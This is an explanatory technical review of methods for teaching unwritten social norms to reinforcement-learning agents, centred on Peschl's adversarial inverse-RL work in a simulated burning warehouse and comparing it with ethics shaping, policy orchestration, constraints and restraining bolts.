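# Teaching unwritten social norms to reinforcement-learning agents with adversarial, multi-objective rewards

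## Unwritten norms and the tools used to teach them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error: the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. It therefore learns what its designers rewarded, but not implicit norms, the unwritten rules of conduct that people follow at work. *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peschl, 2021), a two-page student abstract from Delft University of Technology, tests a way of teaching such norms in a simulated burning warehouse. A robot moves around a grid and earns its reward by standing on one tile, which can represent any useful job, such as calling the fire department or putting out the flames. Lost workers also wander the grid. They escape only if the robot moves onto their squares and picks them up before the run ends after 100 time steps,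 but the robot earns no reward for doing so.

The master's thesis that followed, *Aligning AI with Human Norms* (Peschl, 2021), quantifies the conflict on a six-by-six grid. The tile holds a fire extinguisher, and the robot earns 0.1 for each of its 75 time steps that it spends there. It therefore gives up 0.6 if it takes a six-step detour to fetch a worker, and it earns nothing for fetching them. A well-trained robot goes straight to the extinguisher and stays, because that earns the most reward.

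Peschl deliberately leaves the workers out of the warehouse reward. He concedes that one could in theory write a reward for saving people, but he withholds it so that rescue can represent the norms nobody knows how to write. There are many such norms outside a toy world. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a supermarket shopping robot, whose designer would have to foresee elderly customers in need of help, lost children and wet floors. They add that the right conduct changes with the situation, so a list that is correct today may be wrong later. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use "socially acceptable" behaviour as an example of something hard to specify as a reward. However, people display such behaviour all the time, and anyone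 can record them doing so.

### States, rewards and demonstrations

A state is a description of the world at one moment. In the warehouse it is a stack of grids filled with zeros and ones, one grid for each kind of object, marking where those objects are. An action is what the agent can do next: in the thesis version the robot can move in four directions, pick up a worker in four directions, or do nothing. The policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards counting for a little less,

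r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number no greater than 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest return on average. The hand-written reward for the agent's job is the task reward.

The other input is the demonstration, a recorded run by a person or program that the designer trusts to follow the norm. For the abstract, Peschl used ten runs by people, who mostly walked towards lost workers and neglected the goal tile.

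Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrated behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour makes sense, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds a policy. Too many rewards fit the same behaviour. Someone who walks up to lost workers and picks them up may be collecting one point per worker, or ten, or a small bonus for every step that brings a worker closer. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, as Peschl notes in the thesis, because under it no behaviour is better than any other. Fu and colleagues build on an older result that describes a family of such rewards. If Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ leaves the best policy unchanged. Demonstrations of that policy are therefore not enough to identify which reward in the family produced it. The choice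 affects behaviour only when someone uses the learned reward in an environment that works differently, where two rewards that previously led to the same best policy may lead to different ones.

Peschl learns his reward by training two neural networks against each other, a technique that comes from synthetic data generation. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, the agent's policy is the generator and its moves are the samples. The discriminator receives moves from both the demonstrations and the policy, and estimates the source of each. It contains a function f, the norm model, which scores how closely a move resembles norm-keeping behaviour and serves as the learned reward after training.

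The agent now receives two numbers at each step, one for the task and one for the norm, and the theory treats the pair as a vector. To train on it, the designer can take a weighted sum,

(1 − λ) × task reward + λ × norm model score

where λ, the norm weight, is the share that goes to the norm. Here the ambiguity of learned rewards returns in a practical form. Whether a rescue is worth one point or ten makes no difference to a demonstrator who does nothing but rescue people, but it makes a great deal of difference to an agent that must also tend the extinguisher.

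Different weights give different policies, and some policies are worse than others whatever the weights. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy improves on it in one objective without doing worse in another. Suppose an agent should rescue as many workers and spend as many steps at the extinguisher as possible. A policy that rescues four workers and spends thirty steps at the extinguisher is not Pareto-optimal if another rescues four and spends forty. If a third policy rescues five workers but spends only twenty steps there, the second and third are both Pareto-optimal among these three, and somebody has to decide which of them is wanted.

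### Three opponents called adversarial

The word "adversarial" has three uses in this field, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

In AIRL, the opponent is the agent's own policy, and the norm model must distinguish its behaviour from people's. Each policy update aims to confuse the discriminator, but nobody instructs the policy to break norms. In the method described in Peschl's abstract, the policy also collects the task reward during this training, so it leaves workers behind as it heads for the goal tile. The discriminator then uses those moves as examples of what the demonstrators do not do. Its bad examples are therefore limited to the mistakes of an untrained policy and the violations that the agent happens to commit while pursuing the task reward.

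A more demanding opponent is a policy trained to maximize reward within the limits of the current norm model. It finds conduct that people avoid but the norm model does not yet penalize. The agent does this because the designer has set up training so that exploiting any gap in the norm model earns reward, not because it has a preference for wrongdoing.

The remaining opponent is a person who supplies misleading data. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) uses "adversarial preferences" in this sense, to describe a simulated adviser who favours whichever run breaks more vases. Such a person is not part of the contest between policy and discriminator. A more accurate discriminator does not protect against false demonstrations, because it treats every demonstration as norm-keeping. An agent may therefore do well in adversarial training without having faced a dishonest teacher.

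### From ethics shaping to MORAL

In 2016, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman treated the ethical part of an agent's objective as a hidden fact that the agent must find out. Wu and Lin cite this earlier work but did not use its "Burning Room" dilemma because it has so few states. They added a readily available source of data. Most people behave decently whatever they are doing, so recordings of people shopping, jogging or wandering about should show what decent people do, even if nobody in them is doing the agent's job.

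Ethics shaping first estimates from recordings of human behavior how likely people are to take each action in each state. It then adds a penalty to the task reward when the agent is more likely than people to take an action they almost never take, and a bonus for taking an action they nearly always take when the agent is less likely than people to take it. Otherwise, the task reward is unchanged. The size of the correction grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's choices and people's, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

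In the experiment *Grab a Milk*, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten room to reach a carton of milk. It loses a point per step and gains 20 at the end, and 48,620 routes tie for the shortest. Sixteen babies sit in the room, five of them crying, but they don't affect the task reward. With ethics shaping, the robot learned to step around the quiet babies and visit the crying ones, and it soothed more of them than the "people" in the data had. Wu and Lin attribute this to the robot's planning, since the "people" responded only to babies right next to them.

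Those people were random walkers, programmed to keep the two rules with a probability of 0.95. The experiment therefore assumes that ordinary recordings contain the norm in a clean enough form, which is what makes the method attractive. An action may also be rare because it is pointless, which is why Wu and Lin want data from people with many different aims. The robot's state in *Grab a Milk* is only its position, so it learned which squares to avoid. If somebody had moved a baby, the robot would still have avoided the baby's old square. The state in their two driving experiments consists of seventeen hand-picked features, for the lane and for the distance to the nearest car and the nearest wounded cat or stranded elderly person.

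Wu and Lin also opposed inverse reinforcement learning, arguing that recordings of people doing the agent's own job are expensive, come from few individuals, and may show the job done badly. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) nonetheless used it in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, which wrongly described ethics shaping as an instance of it. They published a journal version in 2019. They dealt with poor demonstrations by having the agent learn the job and the norm separately. One policy learns the job from the task reward, another learns the norm from demonstrations, and a third component, the orchestrator, selects which of the two acts at each step.

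The test case is Pac-Man, with the norm that Pac-Man should not eat ghosts, although the game awards 200 points for each. The hundred demonstration games came from a program trained with a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost and then made to act at random 3% of the time. The norm policy, learned from these games, ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game and scored about 1,269 points, out of a possible 1,370 without eating ghosts. The job policy, which plays for points, averaged about 1,676. The orchestrator is a contextual bandit, a simple learner that picks between options according to the circumstances, and it took into account little more than the distance to the nearest edible ghost. With moderate norm weights, it learned to use the job policy while no ghost was edible and to switch to the norm policy as soon as one was. An observer can see at any moment which policy is in control.

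The result is less impressive as a case of learning an unwritten norm. Noothigattu and colleagues described each move to the learner by four features: dots eaten, game won, ghosts eaten, and game lost. Because "ghosts eaten" was already on the list, the learner only had to infer the sign and size of its weight from the demonstrations. The learned reward also gives some weight to dots, victories and defeats, so the norm policy is a policy for playing Pac-Man without eating ghosts. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), which revisits the experiment, describes "ethical policy" as a label one might be tempted to use for it.

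*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proposes an orchestrator, which would select or blend a virtue-oriented policy, a utilitarian one and one bound by explicit rules. It asks whether agents can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to a single number. The Pac-Man orchestrator did reduce it to one, since it trained on a weighted sum of the two objectives, with a weight that the user sets by hand. Small changes in that weight had a large effect. At a norm weight of 0.215 or below the agent ate ghosts freely, and above 0.22 it ate almost none.

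Noothigattu and colleagues ended by proposing further work, including learning norms with deep networks and without hand-made features, using the differences between people's demonstrations of good behaviour, and learning the weight instead of setting it. Peschl's work takes up all three. The abstract dealt with the features by using networks that took the warehouse grid as direct input. A list of forbidden squares would not have helped, since the workers move at every step. The demonstrators also ignored the goal tile, which answers part of Wu and Lin's objection because nobody has to be good at the robot's job to teach it the norm. The worry about relying on few individuals remains, as there were ten runs in all. In the abstract, Peschl still set the norm weight by hand, trying several values, and assumed that the demonstrated norms agree with one another.

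The thesis and the *MORAL* paper drop that assumption. They learn one norm model per group of demonstrators and find the weights by asking a person to compare pairs of runs. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that this is less interpretable than orchestration, because an observer can't tell which reward a single policy trained on a blend of rewards is following at each step. Both works also replace human demonstrators with a trained program. Peschl expects people to differ from the program only marginally in such simple worlds, but grants that in simulated locomotion, switching from human to synthetic demonstrations has affected how well training works.

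## Deciding whether a norm is a reward or a limit

A weighted sum of rewards lets the agent break a norm if doing so gains it enough on its task, but people often think of norms as limits that nobody may cross, whatever the gain. Reinforcement learning has a formal model for each view, and Peschl compares the two in the thesis before choosing the weighted sum.

A constrained decision process leaves the task reward alone and adds a cost function c and a limit d. The agent looks for the policy that solves

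maximize J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the average return on the task reward and J_c(π) is the average total cost of a run, with later costs discounted in the same way. If there are several norms, there are several costs and limits, and the policy must respect all of them. In the warehouse, c could be 1 for every worker left behind, and d the number of abandoned workers that the designer will tolerate.

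A multi-objective decision process instead uses the vector of task and norm rewards. Each policy π has a vector of average returns, (J_task(π), J_norm(π)), and choosing a best policy requires a preference function that turns this vector into a single number. Peschl uses only weighted sums because an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can train on each one. The Pareto-optimal policies that score highest under at least one weighting form the convex coverage set.

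Treating a norm as a reward lets the robot trade violations for other gains. If bumping into a wall carries a small penalty, the robot will do it whenever the shortcut is worth more than the penalty. A limit on bumps rules out that trade once the robot reaches the limit, but gives it no incentive to reduce bumps further when it is below the limit. Similarly, a robot allowed to abandon two workers will abandon two, even when the second is standing one step off its path.

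### Policies that no weighting finds

Suppose that eight workers are lost and the robot has only four policies to choose from.

| Policy | Steps at the extinguisher | Workers left behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 8 |
| 2 | 35 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 35 | 5 |

A limit of five abandoned workers rules out policy 1, and policies 2 and 4 tie for the most steps at the extinguisher. Policy 4 is not Pareto-optimal, because policy 2 spends as many steps there and abandons one fewer worker. Peschl proves that, in general, if a constrained problem has a solution, at least one of its solutions is Pareto-optimal. If a solution is not Pareto-optimal, some other policy improves on it in one objective without doing worse in the other, so that policy also respects the limit. It cannot get more task reward, because then the first policy would not have been a solution, so it must get the same reward and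 do better on the limited objective. Repeating this step leads to a Pareto-optimal solution.

Suppose the designer instead uses a weighted sum, (1 − λ) × steps − λ × workers left behind. Policy 2 beats policy 1 only if a worker is worth more than 6.25 steps, and it beats policy 3 only if a worker is worth less than 3.75 steps. No λ satisfies both conditions, so no weighting selects policy 2. It is Pareto-optimal and the limit selects it, but it lies outside the convex coverage set. If policy 2 had managed 45 steps, it would have won for any λ between about 0.79 and 0.86. Peschl's theorem is that when every Pareto-optimal policy belongs to the convex coverage set, every limit that some policy can meet has a weighting that recovers a constrained solution. He concedes that in practice nobody knows in advance whether this condition holds.

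The robot can close the gap by tossing a coin before each run to choose between policy 1 and policy 3. It then averages 40 steps and four abandoned workers, which is better than policy 2. But the limit applies only to the average, and half of these runs abandon all eight workers. The weighted sum also doesn't favor the coin toss. At λ = 5/6, where one worker is worth five steps, policy 1, policy 3 and every mixture of them have the same score, so training may settle on either extreme.

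A weighted sum can, however, reproduce strict priority, in which the agent considers its job only after doing as well as possible on the norm. In the example, any λ above 5/6 leads to policy 3. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) relies on a general version of this result that Sherali and Soyster published in 1983. They showed that if some solution respects a ranking of objectives, steep enough weights make it the best one.

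Neufeld and colleagues also explain why strict priority may be undesirable. If a self-driving car's first duty is to avoid collisions, it will never leave the garage, because the garage is perfectly safe and any journey carries some risk. They therefore weaken the ranking, so that a large gain on a lower norm can outweigh a slight loss on a higher one. Setting a collision limit above zero would also let the car leave, provided that someone can say how many collisions are acceptable.

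### A limit on a cost that the agent has to estimate

Peschl's main objection to limits is about norms that the agent must learn. His example is an agent with two actions. The first costs nothing. The second earns more task reward but has a cost of 1, and the person whose norm it is would set the limit at 0.5, so the first action is right. The designer sees only an estimate of each cost, with an independent, normally distributed error of mean zero and standard deviation σ. For a limit d, the agent takes the right action if the second estimate exceeds d and the first does not, which happens with probability

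(1 − Φ((d − 1)/σ)) · Φ(d/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The best choice is d = 0.5, and even then the probability is about 0.96 for σ = 0.25, 0.48 for σ = 1 and 0.36 for σ = 2. The failures are of two kinds. With σ = 1, the forbidden action passes the test in 31% of cases and the agent takes it. In the other 21%, both estimates exceed the limit and the problem has no solution.

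Longer runs accumulate more error. If each step adds an independent error with variance σ², the discounted total has variance σ²/(1 − γ²), because the error at step t is weighted by γᵗ and its variance by γ²ᵗ. (The thesis mistakenly prints 1 − γ in the denominator.) With γ = 0.99, the standard deviation of the total is about seven times that of a single step. This estimate is too low for a neural network, which makes the same error each time it sees the same state. If a robot stands still on a misjudged tile, the same error enters the total at every step, and over a very long run the discounted total approaches 100 times the single-step error.

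Noise also misleads an agent that uses a weighted sum, though less often than one that uses a limit. The thesis doesn't work out the same example for a weighted sum, but the calculation is short. If the norm has so much weight that the agent simply takes the action with the lower estimated cost, it chooses correctly with probability Φ(1/(σ√2)), which is 0.76 for σ = 1 and 0.64 for σ = 2. Any lower weight does worse, because the extra task reward then favours the forbidden action. Part of the difference between the two methods comes from cases where neither action passes the limit, which a designer would notice. If the agent with a limit takes the action with the lower estimate in those cases, its chance of being right at σ = 1 rises from 0.48 to 0.62. Averaging sixteen independent estimates helps far more, because it reduces σ from 1 to 0.25 and raises that chance to 0.96 even without this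 fallback.

The example therefore counts against fixing a limit in advance on a badly estimated cost, but not against limiting things the designer can count, such as collisions. Weights, like limits, require the designer to choose a number in the units of a learned function. Because the scale of a learned reward is ambiguous, the right weight λ is just as unknown as the right limit d, and a designer can try several limits as easily as several weights. Peschl grants that learning the cost and the limit together might be more efficient, and wrote in 2021 that he knew of no attempt to do so for general cost functions. Later work does learn constraints from demonstrations.

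Treating norms as objectives works better than treating them as limits when the norms conflict. If two groups of people teach incompatible rules, there may be no policy that satisfies both limits, in which case the constrained problem has no solution. A weighted sum of objectives always gives some compromise, though not necessarily a good one. Peschl needs such a compromise in the later part of the thesis, where the teachers disagree.

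The choice also depends on the kind of norm. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, distinguish what morality requires from what it merely recommends, such as charity beyond the call of duty. A limit suits "do not steal", but a reward seems more natural for generosity because it is hard to say how little would be too little. Rescuing workers could be treated either way, depending on whether one considers it the robot's duty.

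### When nobody needs to demonstrate the norm

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also object to any learning of norms from observation, because it aligns an agent with people's habits, which may not be ethical. They want someone to state any rule that must hold without exception. Their test case is a walker who finds garbage blocking the path. Throwing it aside is quick but may hit another pedestrian, while carrying it to a bin takes longer. They give the agent one reward for reaching its destination and another for civility. Assuming a civil route exists, they then combine the two into a single reward under which that route is the best policy.

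Many written norms are conditional, which makes them awkward to reward. A rule that cars must stop when pedestrians are at a crossing is satisfied whenever the crossing is empty, so an agent rewarded for compliance can collect more reward by lingering where there are no pedestrians. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) therefore penalizes violations. The designer specifies violations in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "until". A small state machine follows each run and subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever a violation occurs. Because the machine tracks past events, it can handle deadlines and duties that arise only after the agent has broken another rule.

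At first, the designers had to find the size of each penalty by trial and error. *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (AIhub, 2025), by the same three researchers, describes a version called ordered normative restraining bolts, which makes each norm an objective, ranks the norms and computes the penalties that enforce the ranking. Designers can also switch individual norms off and on. In the researchers' grid world, an agent must reach a market by a deadline and should stay out of dangerous areas, with the deadline ranked higher. It enters a dangerous area once, because it has no other way to the market. Later it avoids doing so again, although the detour uses up resources. If an agent has learned optimal behaviour, the method guarantees that it breaks the norms as little as possible, in order of rank. However, the computation needed up to 256 gigabytes of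 memory for two norms in a small world.

The 2026 paper gives up the exact computation so that it can use neural networks. It searches for penalties by training five policies on each of a hundred candidate settings and scoring their behavior. The longest training runs took about five hours each on one processor core, so a full search at that length takes about 2,500 core-hours.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the result in Pac-Man, using the rule against eating ghosts that Noothigattu and colleagues had taught by demonstration. Agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game without the rule and fewer than 0.01 with it. That is fewer than agents ate under the demonstration method, even though those agents played in a larger maze, where ghosts are easier to avoid. In a more telling test, Neufeld and colleagues added a conflicting and more important duty to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. One of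 the two learning algorithms missed that deadline in about 4% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the one violation that the conflict requires. The other missed it in 41% of games and won only 18% of games. When the agents had to learn from screen images, training failed on every rule set with this conflict.

Restraining bolts express norms in logic but still enforce them through rewards. The penalties are added to the task reward, so the agent can only learn policies that are best under some weighting, and it still could not learn policy 2 from the table. The designer must also supply a function that labels each state with the facts the rules mention, such as whether Pac-Man has just eaten a blue ghost. The game provides these facts, but a warehouse camera would not, so the designer would again face an estimation problem. Neufeld and colleagues warn that errors in the labels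 would lead to undeserved or missing penalties.

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues had earlier taken norms from text. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), they used a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant never does. The classifier reads a description of an action and estimates whether it is normal, decent behaviour. It had reached up to 90% accuracy on the comic and about 85% on other texts.

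They tested the classifier in three small text-based worlds. In one, a superhero can stop a bank robbery by a short violent route or a longer peaceful one. An agent trained only on the task favored the violent route, while two agents that multiplied the task reward by the classifier's output almost always took the peaceful one. In another, a post office clerk loses the reward for stamping a form each time it helps somebody. Here the multiplying agents hardly ever helped, because an action with no task reward still earns nothing after multiplication, however kind it is. A third agent, which used the classifier to re-rank its possible actions at every step, did help, and earned about 40% of the highest observed task score.

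This approach needs no demonstrations of any job, but it needs a description of every action, and the wording can change how the agent behaves. Al Nahian and colleagues had crowd workers write three descriptions of each action. With one of the three sets, the superhero mixed decent and violent actions because the classifier had misjudged some descriptions. The classifier's average scores are also a concern. It was more confident that making fun of others is acceptable (0.32) than that it is not (0.20), and it leaned towards disapproval of walking south.

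Agents can also learn norms from punishment. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) study groups of agents that learn separately but can all see who punishes whom. Each agent trains a classifier on these events to predict whether the group will approve of a given behaviour, and has an incentive to punish as the group does. Groups of these agents developed shared norms. The method needs no written rule or trusted teacher, but somebody has to punish violations where the learner can see it, and the group may come to punish harmless things. In the burning warehouse, nobody punishes the robot for walking past a lost worker, so it would have nothing to learn from.

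## Training the norm model against the agent

When nobody has written the rule down and nobody punishes violations, the robot in the burning warehouse can still learn from recordings of people who fetch lost workers. AIRL turns such recordings into a norm model. It rests on an assumption about demonstrators that Fu and colleagues take from earlier work on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: the more reward a run collects, the more often a demonstrator produces it. In symbols,

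p(run) ∝ p(s₀) · ∏ p(s′ | s, a) · exp(r(s, a))

where s₀ is the starting state and the product covers every step of the run. If two runs from the same start are equally feasible and one collects one more unit of reward, that run is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. The assumption leaves room for lapses, since a clumsy run is only less probable than a good one. It also disposes of the trivial reward of zero everywhere, under which a demonstrator would be as likely to wander about as to rescue anybody.

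Learning then means finding the r that makes the recorded runs as probable as possible. Because the formula gives only a proportion (∝), the program has to divide by a sum over all possible runs to make the probabilities add up to one. With nine actions and 75 steps, the robot in Peschl's thesis can choose among about 4 × 10⁷¹ sequences of actions, so this sum is hard to compute. Improving a given r is easier. The program raises the score of moves in the demonstrations and lowers the score of moves that an agent would make if it followed the current reward. It needs such an agent to sample those moves, so AIRL trains a policy alongside the norm model.

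### How the discriminator and the policy take turns

The discriminator estimates the probability that a move came from a demonstration:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

The program looks up π(a|s), the probability that the current policy gives to the action, so f is the only part that it has to learn. It adjusts f to reduce the classification loss

L = −E_demonstrations[log D] − E_agent[log(1 − D)]

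where E is an average over moves and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is small when D is close to 1 on demonstrated moves and close to 0 on the agent's. At each step the policy receives the reward

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s)

The two sides are equal because D/(1 − D) = exp(f)/π. The term −log π grows as the action becomes less probable under the policy, so it rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied.

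Peschl's thesis prints the reward with a plus sign between log D and log(1 − D), but the sign should be a minus. With f = 0 and π = 0.5, D is 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67, so log D is −0.41 and log(1 − D) is −1.10. Subtracting the second from the first gives a reward of 0.69, which equals −log 0.5 as it should, while adding them gives −1.50. With a plus sign, the reward could never exceed −1.39, its value at D = 0.5, and the policy would lose reward for moves that the discriminator rated as almost certainly demonstrations. *MORAL*, by Peschl and colleagues, has the minus sign. The code for the thesis probably had it too, because one of the thesis's plots of this reward has a scale running up to +150.

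In each round of training, the current policy generates a batch of runs. The discriminator then takes some gradient steps on L, with demonstrated moves as positive examples and moves from the new runs as negative ones. The updated f gives a new reward, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm uses that reward to improve the policy. Peschl uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can shift in one update. The rounds continue until the discriminator can no longer distinguish demonstrated moves from the policy's moves and D is 0.5 for every move.

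In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), AIRL's closest relative, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere once the agent has learned to imitate the demonstrators, which makes it useless as a reward. AIRL avoids this by building π into the discriminator. D can then be 0.5 only if exp f equals π, so f records how probable each action is. AIRL also works because it classifies single moves. Fu and colleagues tried an earlier proposal that classifies whole runs, but it failed on all but the simplest of their four benchmark tasks because the discriminator overfitted.

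### What the best discriminator learns

Let ρE(s, a) be the share of the demonstrators' moves in which they are in state s and take action a, and let ρπ(s, a) be the same share for the agent. This pair of state and action contributes −ρE log D − ρπ log(1 − D) to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives D = ρE/(ρE + ρπ), and therefore D/(1 − D) = ρE/ρπ. Since D/(1 − D) is also exp f divided by π,

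f = log π + log(ρE/ρπ)

The policy's reward, f − log π, is then log(ρE/ρπ). It is positive for moves that demonstrators make more often than the agent does and negative for moves that the agent makes more often.

The formula is easier to interpret after separating how often someone visits a state from what they do there. If dE and dπ are the shares of time that demonstrators and agent spend in s, and πE is the demonstrators' own policy, then

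f = log πE(a|s) + log(dE(s)/dπ(s))

Once the agent behaves like the demonstrators, the last term vanishes and f = log πE, which is the end point that Fu and colleagues give. Suppose demonstrators standing next to a lost worker pick the worker up 90% of the time and step away 1% of the time. Picking the worker up then scores −0.11 and stepping away scores −4.61. These scores measure how regularly people do something, not how much it matters to them, so a trivial habit that everybody keeps scores as well as a moral rule that everybody keeps.

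A more serious consequence follows when ρE is zero, meaning that no demonstrator ever made the move. If the agent makes it, the best f for that move is minus infinity, and a real network gives it a very low score. Demonstrators may have avoided the move because it is wrong, or they may never have had occasion to make it. The discriminator receives the same data in both cases, so it cannot distinguish behaviour that people forbid from behaviour that they never showed.

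In the warehouse, this can penalize the agent for doing its job. If demonstrators spend 1% of their time on the extinguisher tile and the agent spends 40%, the agent's reward there is log(0.01/0.40), or about -3.7, per step, although no norm forbids being on the tile. The method in Peschl's two-page abstract ran this risk because the policy already collected the task reward while the norm model was being trained. In the thesis, Peschl first trains the policy on the discriminator's reward alone, then trains a new agent on the finished norm model and the task reward together.

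The demonstrator in the thesis also supplied examples that the people recorded for the abstract had not. It was a program that pursued only rescues. In the run Peschl illustrates, it saves everybody within 24 steps and then walks at random for the remaining 51. A random walk on a six-by-six grid will occasionally cross the extinguisher tile. Peschl concludes that, with enough data, demonstrators can ignore the agent's job without keeping the agent from doing it. The random walk probably helped, and a person who left the building after finishing the rescue would not have provided one.

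The loss does not constrain f in states that neither the demonstrators nor the agent visit. The score in those states depends on how the network extrapolates. This matters once someone freezes the norm model and trains a new agent on it.

### Separating what people want from where they are

Fu and colleagues were not satisfied with f = log πE. They identify it with the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the demonstrator's general prospects in that state, and an advantage depends on the place where the demonstrator worked. If a corridor once led to the workers and rubble now blocks it, the old score still favours walking into the corridor. They therefore build f from two networks:

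f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The network g should capture what the demonstrators want. The terms with h have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the family of additions to a reward that leaves the best policy unchanged, so h can absorb whatever is specific to the environment. Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states meet a condition on how they connect. The designer can then discard h and use g in a new environment.

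They tested this by changing the environment after training. In a small maze, they moved the opening in a wall from one side to the other, and only AIRL with a state-only g reliably led a new agent to the goal. They also disabled and shrank two front legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". An agent trained on g learned to crawl with its hind legs and scored 130, compared with 316 for an agent trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy trained with GAIL to imitate the intact ant. When the environment stayed the same, however, restricting g to the state reduced the score on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, from 1,840 to 892.

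Peschl uses the two networks but keeps the whole of f. The only reasons he gives are that he wanted to stay close to the original implementation and was not looking for a state-only reward. His f takes the states before and after a move as input, but not the action, so two actions with the same outcome get the same score.

Keeping only g could have discarded the rescue norm. Suppose training arrives at h(s) = −n(s), where n(s) is the number of workers still lost. Then γh(s′) − h(s) equals n(s) − γn(s′), which for Peschl's γ of 0.999 is about 1 when the robot picks up a worker and almost 0 otherwise. This term, which the designer was supposed to discard, can therefore hold the entire norm, and nothing in the loss pushes the norm into g instead. The theorem that such additions are harmless does not apply here, because a run stops after 75 steps and the total depends on how many workers are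 still lost at that moment. Keeping all of f preserves the norm but gives up the protection against changed environments that g was meant to provide.

### Ten demonstrations or two thousand

Peschl tested how many demonstrations the norm model needs. He trained a demonstrator in the six-by-six warehouse, with a reward of one point per rescue, until it saved all six workers on average. He added a bonus for varied choices to imitate human inconsistency. He then recorded datasets of 10, 50, 500 and 2,000 of the demonstrator's runs, and for each dataset trained a policy and discriminator from scratch with three random seeds.

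The size of the dataset hardly affected the number of workers saved, and every policy saved close to six, even with ten demonstrations. Dataset size affected the discriminators much more. Peschl tracked how often the discriminator correctly classified the agent's moves ("fake accuracy") and the demonstrated moves ("real accuracy"). With 10 or 50 demonstrations, the discriminator memorised the dataset, so fake accuracy stayed very high even once the agent was behaving much like the demonstrator.

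Each warehouse run starts from a random arrangement of the robot and six workers, and there are about 58 million possible arrangements if no two of them share a square. Ten demonstrations contain only ten of these, so a network large enough to remember them can easily identify the agent by treating every other arrangement as a sign of it, without examining what the agent does. With 500 demonstrations, fake accuracy settled near 0.5, but real accuracy stayed somewhat above 0.5 even with 2,000.

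Memorisation also increases the absolute size of the learned reward. If the discriminator gives the agent's moves a D of 0.4, the agent loses 0.4 points per move, or about 30 over a run of 75 steps. If it has memorised the data and gives the same moves a D of 0.001, the agent loses 6.9 points per move, or more than 500 over the run. Peschl found that smaller datasets led to rewards of larger absolute size and to larger differences between random seeds, even though the demonstrations were identical. A norm weight λ that suits one training run may therefore be badly wrong for the next.

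The agents still learned to rescue people under these inflated penalties, most likely because an equal penalty on every move does not change which move is best. This holds only if the agent cannot end the run. An agent that can end it learns to finish as soon as possible if the reward is always negative, and to prolong the run if the reward is always positive. Peschl fixed every run at 75 steps to keep this kind of bias out of the reward.

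### Reading the accuracy curves

Neither accuracy means much without a measure of the agent's behaviour. A designer should expect high fake accuracy early on, when the agent still walks past lost workers and the discriminator correctly classifies its behaviour as fake. If fake accuracy remains high after the agent has begun to rescue them reliably, memorisation is the likely cause. An accuracy near 0.5 is a good sign only if the agent behaves well. If it doesn't, the discriminator may be too weak to detect the difference, and Peschl found that his network of fully connected layers was insufficient for larger grids.

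The opening values of the curves matter little because they appear before anything has been learned. With f near zero and an untrained policy that chooses evenly among nine actions, a fresh discriminator gives D = 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.9 for every move, so real accuracy is 1 and fake accuracy is 0. When D = 0.5 everywhere, the loss L is 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39, or 0.69 in programs that average its two halves. A loss that settles far below this reference value alongside good behaviour is another symptom of memorisation.

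Holding back some demonstrations from training gives a more direct test of memorisation. If the discriminator correctly classifies the demonstrations it trained on far more often than the held-back ones, it is relying on memory. Peschl's real accuracy covers only the training demonstrations, so it can't show whether the discriminator has memorised them or learned a genuine difference in behaviour.

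He changed his settings when he moved from the warehouse to Delivery, a larger grid world in which a robot delivers packages and can also help people, clean tiles and avoid breaking vases.

| Setting | Burning warehouse | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Grid and length of run | 6 × 6, 75 steps | 16 × 16, 50 steps |
| Demonstrations | 10 to 2,000 | 1,000 per demonstrator |
| Hidden layers in g and h | fully connected, with 256, 512 and 256 units | three convolutional layers |
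| Discriminator's learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Policy's learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Moves per discriminator batch | 512 | 512 |
| Runs per policy update | 12 | 4 |
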